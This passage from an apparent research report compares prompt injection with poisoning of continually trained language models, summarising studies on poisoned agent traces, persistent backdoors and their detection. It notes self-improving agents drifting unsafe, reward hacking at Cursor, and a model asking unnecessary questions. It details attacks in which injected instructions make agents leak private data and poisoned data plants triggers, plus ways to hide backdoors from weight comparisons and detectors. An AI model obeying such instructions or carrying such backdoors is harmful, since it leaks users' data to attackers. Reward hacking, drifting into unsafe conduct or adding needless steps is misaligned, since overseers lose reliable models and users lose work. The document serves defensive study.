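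A problem in a note can go unnoticed even when the note is readable. The judge in *SkillJack* could read every skill and still missed most of the malicious ones. Notes may also outlast poisoned weights, because a provider that moves to a new base model will probably keep the memory files.

The boundary between prompt injection and weights injection also disappears if the developer trains the model on what the agent has stored. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* lists several research systems, including SkillRL and Skill-SD, that already combine skills with training a model's weights. In such a system, a hostile note could change the weights if nobody deletes it before training.

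### Traces used for training

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a prompt injection can become a weights injection. It studies a common way to train agents, in which a developer has a strong "teacher" model do tasks, saves its traces, and trains a smaller "student" model to imitate them. The attacker controls something the teacher reads, such as a web page or the output of a tool, but has no direct access to the training data.

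The attack works in four steps:

1. The attacker hides an instruction in the page or tool output, telling the agent to send private information to an outside server.
2. The teacher reads it while collecting data and obeys.
3. The trace, which now contains both the instruction and the harmful action, goes into the training set.
4. The developer trains the student on the traces, and the student learns to do the same when it sees that text.

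The researchers tested this in two simulated environments. In one, agents handled retail customers' requests using tools, including a fake compliance logger that returned the hidden instruction. In the other, agents browsed websites with the instruction hidden in the page's code.

| | Retail tools | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 4,000 | about 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
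| Student model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Attack success before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after training | 100% | 91.65% |
| Ordinary tasks completed before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The student models got much better at their intended tasks, so a developer who checked only those tasks would have considered the update a success. In the web test, the poisoned traces had also passed two checks by other language models, one that described the goal of each trace and another that kept only the traces that made sense.

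Boisvert and colleagues raise the objection that this might just be prompt injection. In these tests, the trigger for the backdoor was the same hidden instruction that had worked on the teacher, so the attacker still had to put it in front of the student. The table therefore includes success rates from before the training for comparison. The instruction already worked on the students some of the time, and the training made it work almost every time.

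The students therefore became far more vulnerable to one particular prompt injection, which is a narrower result than a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger. Some of the increase may have come from a general improvement in tool use, because the students were compared with themselves before any of this training.

To plant backdoors with harmless-looking triggers, the researchers edited the training data directly. With the retail tools, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 raised it to 97%. In the web environment, the attack needed 225 examples to succeed at all. These numbers are similar to the few hundred documents or ratings that worked in the experiments on text and feedback. Larger models were no safer, as 200 poisoned examples produced a success rate of 47% on a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.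 Further training on clean data did not remove backdoors of this kind.

Screening the traces gave only limited protection, even though the hidden instruction was in plain text. Boisvert and colleagues ran four models designed to detect unsafe content over the data. On the web traces, the best model caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. It missed 372, more than the 225 that had some effect when planted directly. On the retail traces, the best model caught only 21% and wrongly flagged half of the clean traces, mostly because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers.

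The attack fails if the teacher ignores the hidden instruction, because it produces no harmful action to copy. Making agents more resistant to prompt injection therefore also protects models later trained on their traces. The web experiment used Llama 3.1 70B as its teacher, and a newer model might have followed the instruction less often.

*Malice in Agentland* also differs from weights injection in the strict sense, because the developer sent out a teacher model to collect data, and that data changed a different model. The two become the same if a provider trains its next version on traces from its customers' agents. Customers would probably reject some of the bad results, but they may be satisfied with an agent that finishes the job while leaking data in the background, and training on their approval would reinforce the leak too.

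## How long does a planted behaviour last, and what does an attacker gain by waiting?

A planted behaviour stays in a model's weights until further training removes it or the provider replaces the model. In experiments, ordinary backdoors often faded after a few rounds of clean training, while some that researchers designed to last survived almost intact. Those researchers mostly gave the attacker powers that an outsider lacks. Nobody seems to have measured how long a planted behaviour survives in a commercial model that keeps learning from its users, but in most cases it probably isn't permanent.

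### Why later training can erase a backdoor

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. It can happen when the gradients of the new and old examples have a negative inner product. One training step does little damage, but thousands can ruin a skill. Later training can erase an attacker's false answer or backdoor just as it can erase useful knowledge.

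In the toy example, 40 poisoned examples raised the chance of the false answer from 4.7% to 51%. It would take about 37 clean examples on the same question to bring it down to 23%, 90 to reach 11%, and 220 to get back to 4.7%. A planted behaviour might therefore fade quickly at first and then linger at a low rate.

A backdoor with an unusual trigger is harder to erase by training on clean data, because clean data almost never contain the trigger and so don't directly correct the model's response to it. The backdoor fades only if training on other inputs happens to change the weights it depends on.

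Developers who want a model to keep learning have to limit forgetting. They can mix old examples into the new data, which is called *replay*, or penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Either method may also protect a backdoor that they don't know about.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Guo, Kumar and Tourani tested what happens to a backdoor as a network learns one task after another. Their main comparison used ResNet18, a network that classifies images, and a set of small photographs split into five tasks of two object types each. They planted backdoors during the first task, so that the network labelled a picture of a dog as a cat when the picture contained the trigger, and then trained the network on the other four tasks. To limit forgetting,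 they used Learning without Forgetting, an algorithm that trains the network to keep its old predictions while it learns new ones.

Three ordinary backdoors had average success rates of 73% to 75% across the five tasks. Those averages overstate how well the backdoors lasted, because they include the early tasks, when the backdoors still worked. In the paper's illustration, all three failed after two or three new tasks. The network at first relied on the trigger but later relied on the dog's face.

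Two backdoors designed for persistence averaged 90% and 92%. For the Latent Task Backdoor, the attacker controls the training of one task and plants the backdoor in the neurons that matter most to that task. These neurons changed by an average of 0.05 in later training, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen ones. For the Blind Task Backdoor, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the loss, so that losing the backdoor counts as an error in every later task.

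Guo and colleagues repeated the latent attack with two networks, three image datasets and six continual-learning algorithms. Four of the algorithms (Synaptic Intelligence, Elastic Weight Consolidation, Context-Dependent Gating and Learning without Forgetting) limit changes to what the network has learned, and two (Deep Generative Replay and A-GEM) use replay. The attack's success rate never fell below 82%.

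An outsider who can only supply inputs cannot choose neurons or rewrite the loss calculation, so the ordinary backdoors, which faded, are the better comparison for weights injection. But those backdoors were tested in image classifiers, which chose between a few categories and learned them in separate blocks, whereas an update to a chatbot mixes thousands of subjects. The paper's one test on text used BERT, an older language model, to sort messages by topic. A baseball player's name made it label hockey messages as baseball 93.4% of the time on average, and 85% of the time after the last of ten tasks. The latent attack can therefore work on text, but sorting messages is much simpler than writing answers.

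### Backdoors in language models that users retrain

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies small language models. In its scenario, an attacker plants a backdoor in a model and publishes it, and honest users then download the model and fine-tune it on clean data. The backdoored task is judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and the trigger is supposed to make the model refuse to answer.

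The users in this experiment retrained the model first on clean film reviews, then on maths and programming problems mixed with some film reviews. The table compares an ordinary trigger made of rare words with P-Trojan, the paper's persistent design.

| Model | Trigger | Success at release | After clean reviews | After maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Ordinary | 100% | 70% | 10% |
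| Qwen2.5-0.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In P-Trojan, the attacker searches for a trigger whose poisoned examples have gradients similar to those of the clean task, so training on clean reviews then strengthens the backdoor too. The similarity was 0.20 for the ordinary trigger and 0.60 for P-Trojan, where 1 means that the gradients point in exactly the same direction. Triggers that Cui and colleagues had optimised only for immediate success also started at a 100% success rate but ended between 15% and 29%, so gradient similarity seems to be what made P-Trojan last.

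This attacker has the model's weights and controls its training before release, which is far more access than an attacker has in weights injection. An outsider can't calculate the gradients of a closed model. If a provider builds on a public model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, an outsider could calculate them for the public version and hope that they still roughly apply after the provider's own training. There seems to be no published test of this.

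Protecting a model from forgetting also protected the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the final round for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 67%, and the model's accuracy on clean reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Freezing part of the model kept the backdoor at 100%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with 46% without freezing. A provider that solves catastrophic forgetting might therefore lose one of its accidental defences against backdoors.

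### Backdoors planted before a model becomes an assistant

The best-known work on persistence is Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024), *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor successfully planted through fine-tuning may survive later safety training on clean data. They say its main limitation is that the poisoning happened after the model's initial training and used large amounts of malicious data. It's unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access.

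Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned 0.1% of the text that models learned from at the start. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and then turned them into chatbots with clean examples and preference training. Three of their four attacks had measurable effects afterwards:

- A trigger that produced gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts, and still worked when the poison was only 0.001% of the data.
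- Another trigger made most of the models reveal more of their private instructions than a handwritten attack could extract.
- A bias towards certain products and false facts persisted without any trigger.

The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive, which differs from the result in *Sleeper Agents*. One possible reason is that safety training largely teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it directly opposes this backdoor, while nothing in ordinary training opposes a trigger for gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may also have been too weak to learn the pattern, since the trigger often made them produce incoherent text.

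A backdoor's success immediately after poisoning is a poor guide to how long it will last. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues gave models with the language-switching backdoor at least 1,700 more training steps on clean data. Nearly all versions of the backdoor had worked almost perfectly at the start, but they slowly weakened by amounts that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

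The strongest evidence of persistence comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues' *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and poisoned 0.1% of the initial data. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address.

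Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in the work of someone at that company without the attacker doing anything. They gave each prompt to the agent 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. In the largest model, the file path worked on 92.7% of prompts and the rare string on 10.5%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the path was part of the user's request while the rare string was in text attached to an unrelated task.

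Clean training barely affected the file-path backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after the model learned to imitate examples, 91.3% after preference training, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one.

The 92.7% came from poisoned documents that stated the rule as if it were a fact about how a system worked. Poisoned sample conversations showing the behaviour achieved only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations easily overwrites a conversational habit but does not change a belief. If so, the pages a deployed model reads might have a more lasting effect than its conversations, at least where the provider trains directly on both.

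The attacker supplied a lot of poison, though, about 500,000 documents at 0.1%. The rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000, so these low figures, each from a single training run, are noisy. The attack also planted one fixed command, and the paper leaves open whether more flexible behaviour would last as well.

### Passing a planted bias to the next model

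A new model can inherit a planted behaviour if the provider trains it on the old model's answers. This kind of training is called *distillation*, and Boisvert and colleagues used the same teacher-and-student arrangement for agents.

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-weight teacher model on 10,000 examples, 25 of which were product review summaries that included an advertisement for an invented company. The teacher then put the advertisement in 69.4% of its review summaries. A two-billion-weight student model trained on the teacher's answers put it in 76.9%. The paper describes this as amplification, but the results varied by about 7 to 10 percentage points between three runs, so the difference could be chance.

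The result was clearer in a second test, in which the researchers spread 50 poisoned examples over many kinds of task. On unfamiliar tasks, the advertisement appeared in 5.6% of the teacher's answers but 33.4% of those from the student, which had learned to advertise from the teacher.

The attacker in this study is a contractor who writes both the questions and the answers, so the attack would probably be harder for an ordinary user. A student model is also less likely to inherit a backdoor with a rare trigger this way, because the teacher shows the behaviour only if a prompt contains the trigger. But replacing the model may not remove a bias that has no trigger.

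### The case for waiting

Goedecke argues that weights injection would let attackers be patient. An attacker using prompt injection has to hope that the model they reach has the right access at that moment, while one who can plant backdoors through continuous learning can poison many models and wait. If one of those models later gains access to something sensitive, such as payments, the backdoor can take effect then, even if the model is not exposed to prompt injection at the time.

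Hu and colleagues' experiment supports part of this. Their models took in the poisoned text before they could use any tools, and the backdoor produced few harmful commands at that stage. The backdoor emerged after clean training taught the models to act as agents. The attacker could also change the program at the web address at any time, so they wouldn't need to decide in advance what to steal.

The argument is strongest for backdoors with naturally occurring triggers and for false beliefs that need no trigger. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker still has to get it into the context later, which brings back much of the difficulty of prompt injection.

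An attacker would have a better chance of success by targeting many models, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack works only if the provider trains on the poisoned examples, the model learns from them, the behaviour survives later training, the model gains valuable access, and the trigger then appears. If each of these five conditions independently has a 50% chance of being met, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Against 20 unrelated models, the chance of at least one success is about 47%.

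But an attacker would struggle to find 20 such models today. Few companies are known to update a deployed model quickly from its users' behaviour, and customers often share one set of weights. If providers gave every customer a separate learning model, the attacker would have far more targets but would have to get hostile content to each one.

### The costs of waiting

Someone who uses prompt injection to steal data knows that it worked when the data arrive. Someone who poisons training data has to wait for the next release. That wait was about five hours at Cursor's published pace, but would probably be months for a large chatbot. The attacker can then test the new model for the planted behaviour. If the model behaves normally, a filter may have removed the poisoned examples, the company may never train on that kind of conversation, or there may have been too few examples. The attacker can't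 tell which, so they don't know what to change. With private adapters, an outsider may have no way to run the test.

Frequent updates give an attacker quicker feedback, but they also give the model more opportunities to forget the planted behaviour. A five-hour cycle means about 144 updates a month. If each update removed 1% of the planted effect, less than a quarter would remain after 30 days. With four releases a year and the same loss per update, 96% would remain after a year. The 1% is an assumption, and a quarterly release involves much more training than a five-hourly update, so the real gap is probably smaller.

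An attacker can counteract this decay by continuing to send poisoned examples, which someone who poisoned a model's initial training data can't do. But this takes more work and gives the provider more chances to notice.

A backdoor also has to decay nearly completely before the model is safe from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If it still works once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 28% for 32 attempts and 95% for 300. Repeated attempts help the attacker much less if the first failure alerts the victim.

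A model may be replaced before it forgets a planted behaviour. Composer 1.5's documentation was removed within a few months of Cursor's experiment with the model, which suggests that replacement can come quickly. A provider can also return to an older checkpoint. Goedecke's point that learning may not carry over to a new model therefore weakens his argument about patient attackers. But he also expects customers to resist upgrading if they would lose what their model has learned about their work, which would keep a poisoned model in use for longer.

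### Can prompt injection wait too?

Prompt injection and weights injection differ less here than Goedecke suggests. An attacker can leave a hostile page online for months, and it will affect any vulnerable assistant that opens it, including one that only recently gained access to payments. If an assistant saves the page's instructions in its stored notes, they can take effect even later. The attacker can also rewrite the page whenever it stops working, without another round of training.

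Prompt injection can't affect an assistant that never reads the attacker's text, so an attacker gains most by waiting when a well-guarded target shares a model with less careful users. For example, a company might let its payment agent read only internal invoices, while the agent's provider trains the underlying model on web pages that other customers' assistants have opened.

Even then, the planted content has to remain useful. The fraudster who targeted the garden company needs the bank account to still be open when Carla asks where to send her money, but banks close accounts they connect with fraud. With prompt injection, the fraudster could put a new account number on the page the same afternoon.

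## Which attack is easier to detect and trace?

A prompt injection is usually easier to trace than a weights injection, because the hostile text and the harmful action appear in the same log. It is less clear which is easier to catch before it does damage. A detector has to recognise a prompt injection before the model acts on it, whereas a provider may have hours or months to inspect training data before the model learns from it. But that data may contain nothing that looks hostile, and nobody seems to have a reliable method for finding an unknown planted behaviour in a model's weights.

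### Finding a prompt injection

If somebody kept the log of Anna's conversation, an investigator can run the same model with and without the fraudster's page. The model's answers vary, so this may take a few dozen runs, but it directly tests whether the page caused the model's behavior, and it costs very little.

Somebody has to suspect a problem first, though. An agent can read hundreds of pages during one task, and Anna might have no reason to look at any of them until the company asks why she hasn't paid.

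Spotting an injection as it arrives is harder, because attackers disguise their instructions. Some put the instruction inside structured data, so that it looks like part of a file. Others split it into fragments that make sense only when the model combines them. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, tested eight existing defences against a wider range of such tricks and found clear weaknesses in defences that had done well on older tests. Their detector looks for any task in the text that isn't part of the model's intended job. It missed substantially fewer attacks, with a modest increase in false alarms over the best of the other defences. It probably wouldn't catch a page that just states a false account number, because that adds no new task.

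A missed prompt injection still leaves readable text, though. Once the provider knows what the fraudster's page looks like, it can search old logs for other customers whose assistants opened the page.

### Finding poisoned examples in the data

Poisoned examples are readable too, but many of them look harmless. The fraudster's notice looks wrong only to someone who knows the company's real account number. An attacker's thumbs up on a program with a security flaw looks like any other rating, because many honest users also approve flawed code.

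Perplexity filters, which flag unpredictable text, should catch Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents or a trigger made of rare characters. They are nearly useless on the answers in a ratings attack, because the provider's own model generated them. Defenders would do better to look for the attacker's unusual prompts.

Spectral filters run every training example through the model and look for a group with unusual internal activity. They need the training data, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that an auditor who receives a finished model doesn't have it. A provider that trains its own model has the data, but the filters work only if there are enough poisoned examples to stand out, and those examples probably also have to resemble each other.

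A provider can also have another language model judge each item. The best judge in *Malice in Agentland* missed nearly a third of the poisoned web traces, and the judge in *SkillJack* missed most of the malicious skills. Attackers can use language models too. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes AutoBackdoor, a system in which AI agents write trigger phrases that fit their context and evade detectors built on GPT models.

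Even with a good judge, a provider may not be able to tell whether it is under attack. Suppose an update contains a million items, 250 of them poisoned, and a judge catches 90% of the poisoned items while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned items and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged item in 45 is poisoned. The provider could discard every flagged item and lose only about 1% of the update, but to find out whether anyone had attacked it, it would have to read thousands of flagged items, nearly all of them clean.

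### Comparing the model before and after

An update can change billions of weights by small amounts, and nobody can recognise a backdoor by reading the numbers. According to RAND's *Model Manipulation*, altered weights can cause silent misbehaviour that is difficult to detect. That finding concerns attackers who tamper with a model directly, but weights changed through training are no easier to read.

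The provider of a continually learning model does have one advantage over someone who downloads a model from a stranger, which is that it can keep the previous checkpoint and subtract. Let Δ*W* be the change in one layer's weights and *h* the layer's input. The update changes the layer's output by Δ*W h*, and a standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits this into separate terms:

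Δ*W h* = *σ*₁(*v*₁ · *h*)*u*₁ + *σ*₂(*v*₂ · *h*)*u*₂ + …

In each term, *v* is the kind of input that the change responds to, *u* is the direction in which it pushes the output, and *σ* is its strength. If an update has taught the model to respond to a trigger, one of these terms might be large for prompts with the trigger and small for other prompts. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), for example, activity along a single direction taken from the weight change in an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the prompts were harmful.

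Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the weight change into words. In 11 of their 12 settings, the ten highest-ranked tokens included one that named the backdoor. This is probably the most encouraging result for providers, although somebody still has to recognise that word in the list. A real update also teaches a model thousands of legitimate things, and the words for those could push the backdoor's word out of the top ten.

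Petrowitsch and colleagues also found ways to hide a backdoor from each type of comparison. Penalising the model during training for giving the backdoor's words any probability on clean inputs can defeat methods that compare outputs or internal activity. Reordering the model's hidden units, or training only certain layers, defeats the comparison of weights. These methods matter a lot to someone who downloads a model from an untrusted source, but much less for weights injection, where the provider controls the training code, so an outsider can't use any of them.

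Haselhorst and colleagues compare internal activity instead. They train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activity on around ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models new prompts and look for those where the models' activity still differs.

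They tested this on models including eight with backdoors, using 518 groups of ten prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method's top-ten lists scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning often ranked highly too, which could help an investigator find the trigger. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. This seems reasonable for a backdoor about Harry Potter, one of their examples, but less so for one about a small garden company.

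### Scanning for an unknown trigger

The best-known scanner for backdoors comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, designed it for someone who has a model's files but knows neither the trigger nor what it does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different settings. The model often repeats pieces of its training data.
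2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of some ordinary questions and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, give less varied answers, and depart from what it would otherwise have said.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner found 36 of these, or 88%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other six backdoored models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger for five.

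Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, 13 tests would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. A provider that updates its model every five hours would get one or two false alarms a month even at a rate of 1%.

Detection rates also tend to fall when another team does the testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and neither did as well as its developers had reported. Their own scanner may have a similar problem, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that one of their backdoored models had memorised its poisoned data.

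The scanner can detect only some kinds of weights injection. It was tested on models that had learned by imitating examples containing both the trigger and the bad response. A model that learns from ratings might not memorise anything the scanner could use. The scanner also would not find the false account number that Carla received, because that answer needs no trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. Only someone with the model's files can run it, so customers of a closed model would have to rely on the provider to run it.

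Triggers based on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, however worded, are harder to find than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*ToxScreen* (2026) tested detectors on six backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Trying possible triggers one at a time could recover a one-token trigger, and a matching clean model produced no comparable result. But a sweep through a model's whole vocabulary also found many strings that worked as general jailbreaks, and telling these apart from the planted trigger required a second measurement. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which may be another account of the same benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor.

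### Watching for the moment a backdoor activates

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers have used probes to recognise when backdoored test models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random bad case higher than a random normal one. Some of these probes worked even with no information about the trigger in their training data.

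A probe can't show that a model is safe before release, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It could raise an alarm during use, but most alarms would be false because triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags one normal prompt in a thousand, there will be about a thousand false alarms for every real one.

A reliable method for detecting a backdoor may also reveal little about how the backdoor works. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. Some internal features reliably became active when the trigger was present, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Other features, further along the model's main path of computation, did control the language change.

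### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

A backdoor in a model's weights can escape detection, at least if the person who plants it also trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a secret way to get any application approved, such as changing the last few digits of the amount requested. The bank can check that the model is accurate on typical applications, but random checks will almost never include one with the secret change.

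The formal definition compares the backdoored model with one that an honest company would have produced. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *A*,

|Pr[*A*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*A*(honest model) = 1]| is negligible.

Here, *A* outputs 1 when it classifies a model as having a backdoor. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter *n*, which the attacker can increase. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in *n*. Any test fast enough to use would then beat chance by at most a tiny margin.

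Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results:

- **If the bank can only query the model**, the company can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. It adds a component that checks each input for a digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.
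- **If the bank can also read all the weights and the training data**, the company can still hide a backdoor in certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. It follows the agreed training method exactly but chooses those numbers from a doctored source. The proof assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

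Both proofs need a malicious trainer, but the attacker in weights injection can't add a signature checker to the model or choose the random numbers. The theorem for an inspector who can see everything also doesn't cover large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because spectral methods exist for finding them. They don't prove this, and an attack can escape every practical detector without being mathematically undetectable.

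A later theorem applies more closely to weights injection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who conveys a secret rule for what counts as a trigger to the model only through the labels on training examples. The attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and if the training process can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same process.

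Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacked models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both groups of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

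Getting the examples is difficult in practice, because a provider that doesn't know about an attack has no collection of triggers to learn from. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing trigger-search method. This worked for triggers made of up to eight separate strings, though it usually needed more examples, and mostly failed for triggers made of ten. The theorem applies to reconstructing a trigger, not to noticing that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who tailor the training inputs themselves to a secret key, which some outsiders could do because they write whole documents.

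### What behavioural tests miss

General benchmarks usually don't reveal a narrow attack. For instance, the knowledge score in Hillel and colleagues' ratings experiment barely moved. If an attack changes the answers to a fraction *r* of all questions, a test of *n* random questions has a 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. If the attack changes the answer to one question in a million and the test has 10,000 questions, that chance is about 1%. Even if the test included that question, one extra wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

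A targeted test can be much smaller. After the attack on computer code in the same study, the model wrote the security flaw into 60% of its programs. A tester who asked for five programs and checked them for that flaw would find it at least once 99% of the time. Models sometimes make this mistake without any attack, so the tester should also run the same test on the old checkpoint and compare the rates.

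The tester has to know what to look for, though. Microsoft says that testing for known behaviours is relatively straightforward and that unknown ones are the bigger challenge. A provider can test every update for likely targets, such as payment details, security flaws and refusals, but it is much harder to list the possible triggers. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment required the word "anthropic" in a file path, which a tester would have needed some luck to include.

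Triggers are often less precise than their designers intended, which makes backdoors easier to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger could activate the backdoor in all three families of models they examined. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. But they warn that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger. An outsider might try this by supplying examples in which a similar phrase leads to a normal answer.

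### From a bad answer to the example that caused it

If Carla reports the false account number, the provider can find out when it entered the weights by running her question on the saved checkpoints. To search a month's 144 updates, the provider could test the middle checkpoint first, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests, provided that the false answer appeared at one point and stayed.

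The provider can then search the data used in that update. A plain text search for the account number takes little compute and will probably find the fraudster's page or a conversation that quoted it. The search won't work if the poisoned examples share no distinctive wording. For example, two hundred approved programs with the same security flaw might all look different, and none needs to contain the phrase that a later user types.

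*Influence methods* are designed for this harder case. They estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, adds up the inner products described earlier:

influence of *a* on *b* = sum over checkpoints of *η* ∇*L*(*a*) · ∇*L*(*b*)

Here, *b* is the bad answer under investigation and *a* is any example in the training data. The provider ranks all the examples by this total and inspects the highest-ranked ones. For a rated answer, it also has to multiply the total by the rating, because a thumbs down moves the weights in the opposite direction.

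The method needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint in the sum. Calculating gradients accounts for most of the computation in training, so tracing one answer through a whole update takes roughly as much computation as one pass of training over the data for each checkpoint used. The provider could store the gradients for later investigations, but for a model with seven billion weights, at two bytes for each entry, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes and a million take up 14 petabytes. Practical versions compress the gradients or use only some of the layers, so they need fewer resources but are less accurate.

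Scoring the examples is manageable for one small update, particularly if the provider scores only those on the relevant subject. It would be much harder for the months of data behind a major release.

A high score doesn't prove that an example was hostile, or even that it caused the problem. An honest customer's question about the same company might also score highly. A stronger test is to return to the earlier checkpoint, repeat the update without the suspected examples, and see whether the bad answer comes back. The provider should remove all the suspected examples together, since removing one of 200 poisoned examples would probably change almost nothing.

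If the provider has deleted the data, the model may still contain traces of it. In Microsoft's experiments, backdoored models leaked texts, many of which closely matched the poisoned examples used to train them. Such a leak might show an investigator what the attacker wrote, but not which account it came from. Even a provider that kept the data may have removed users' identities from it to protect privacy.

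### Drift without an attacker

A model can also get worse between two checkpoints without anyone attacking it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, presented at the ICLR conference, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined changes in the model, memory, tools and workflow of agents that improve themselves through experience. Harmful changes were widespread, even in agents built on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as their memories accumulated, and others introduced security vulnerabilities when they created or reused tools. The study also reports reward hacking during deployment, like the two cases at Cursor.

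Drift of this kind makes detection harder. If ordinary updates often make a model refuse less or write worse code, a test that detects such a change can't show that it was deliberate. Staff who see these changes every week may also stop investigating them.

Tracing can help distinguish an attack from drift. If the most influential examples come from thousands of long-standing customers with different concerns, the cause is probably drift. If they come from a few new accounts that all asked about the same garden company, the provider should suspect an attack. Sometimes the provider's own rules are the cause, as with Composer's unnecessary questions. An attacker with many accounts and varied prompts would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary customers.

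## What can stop hostile content before it changes the weights?

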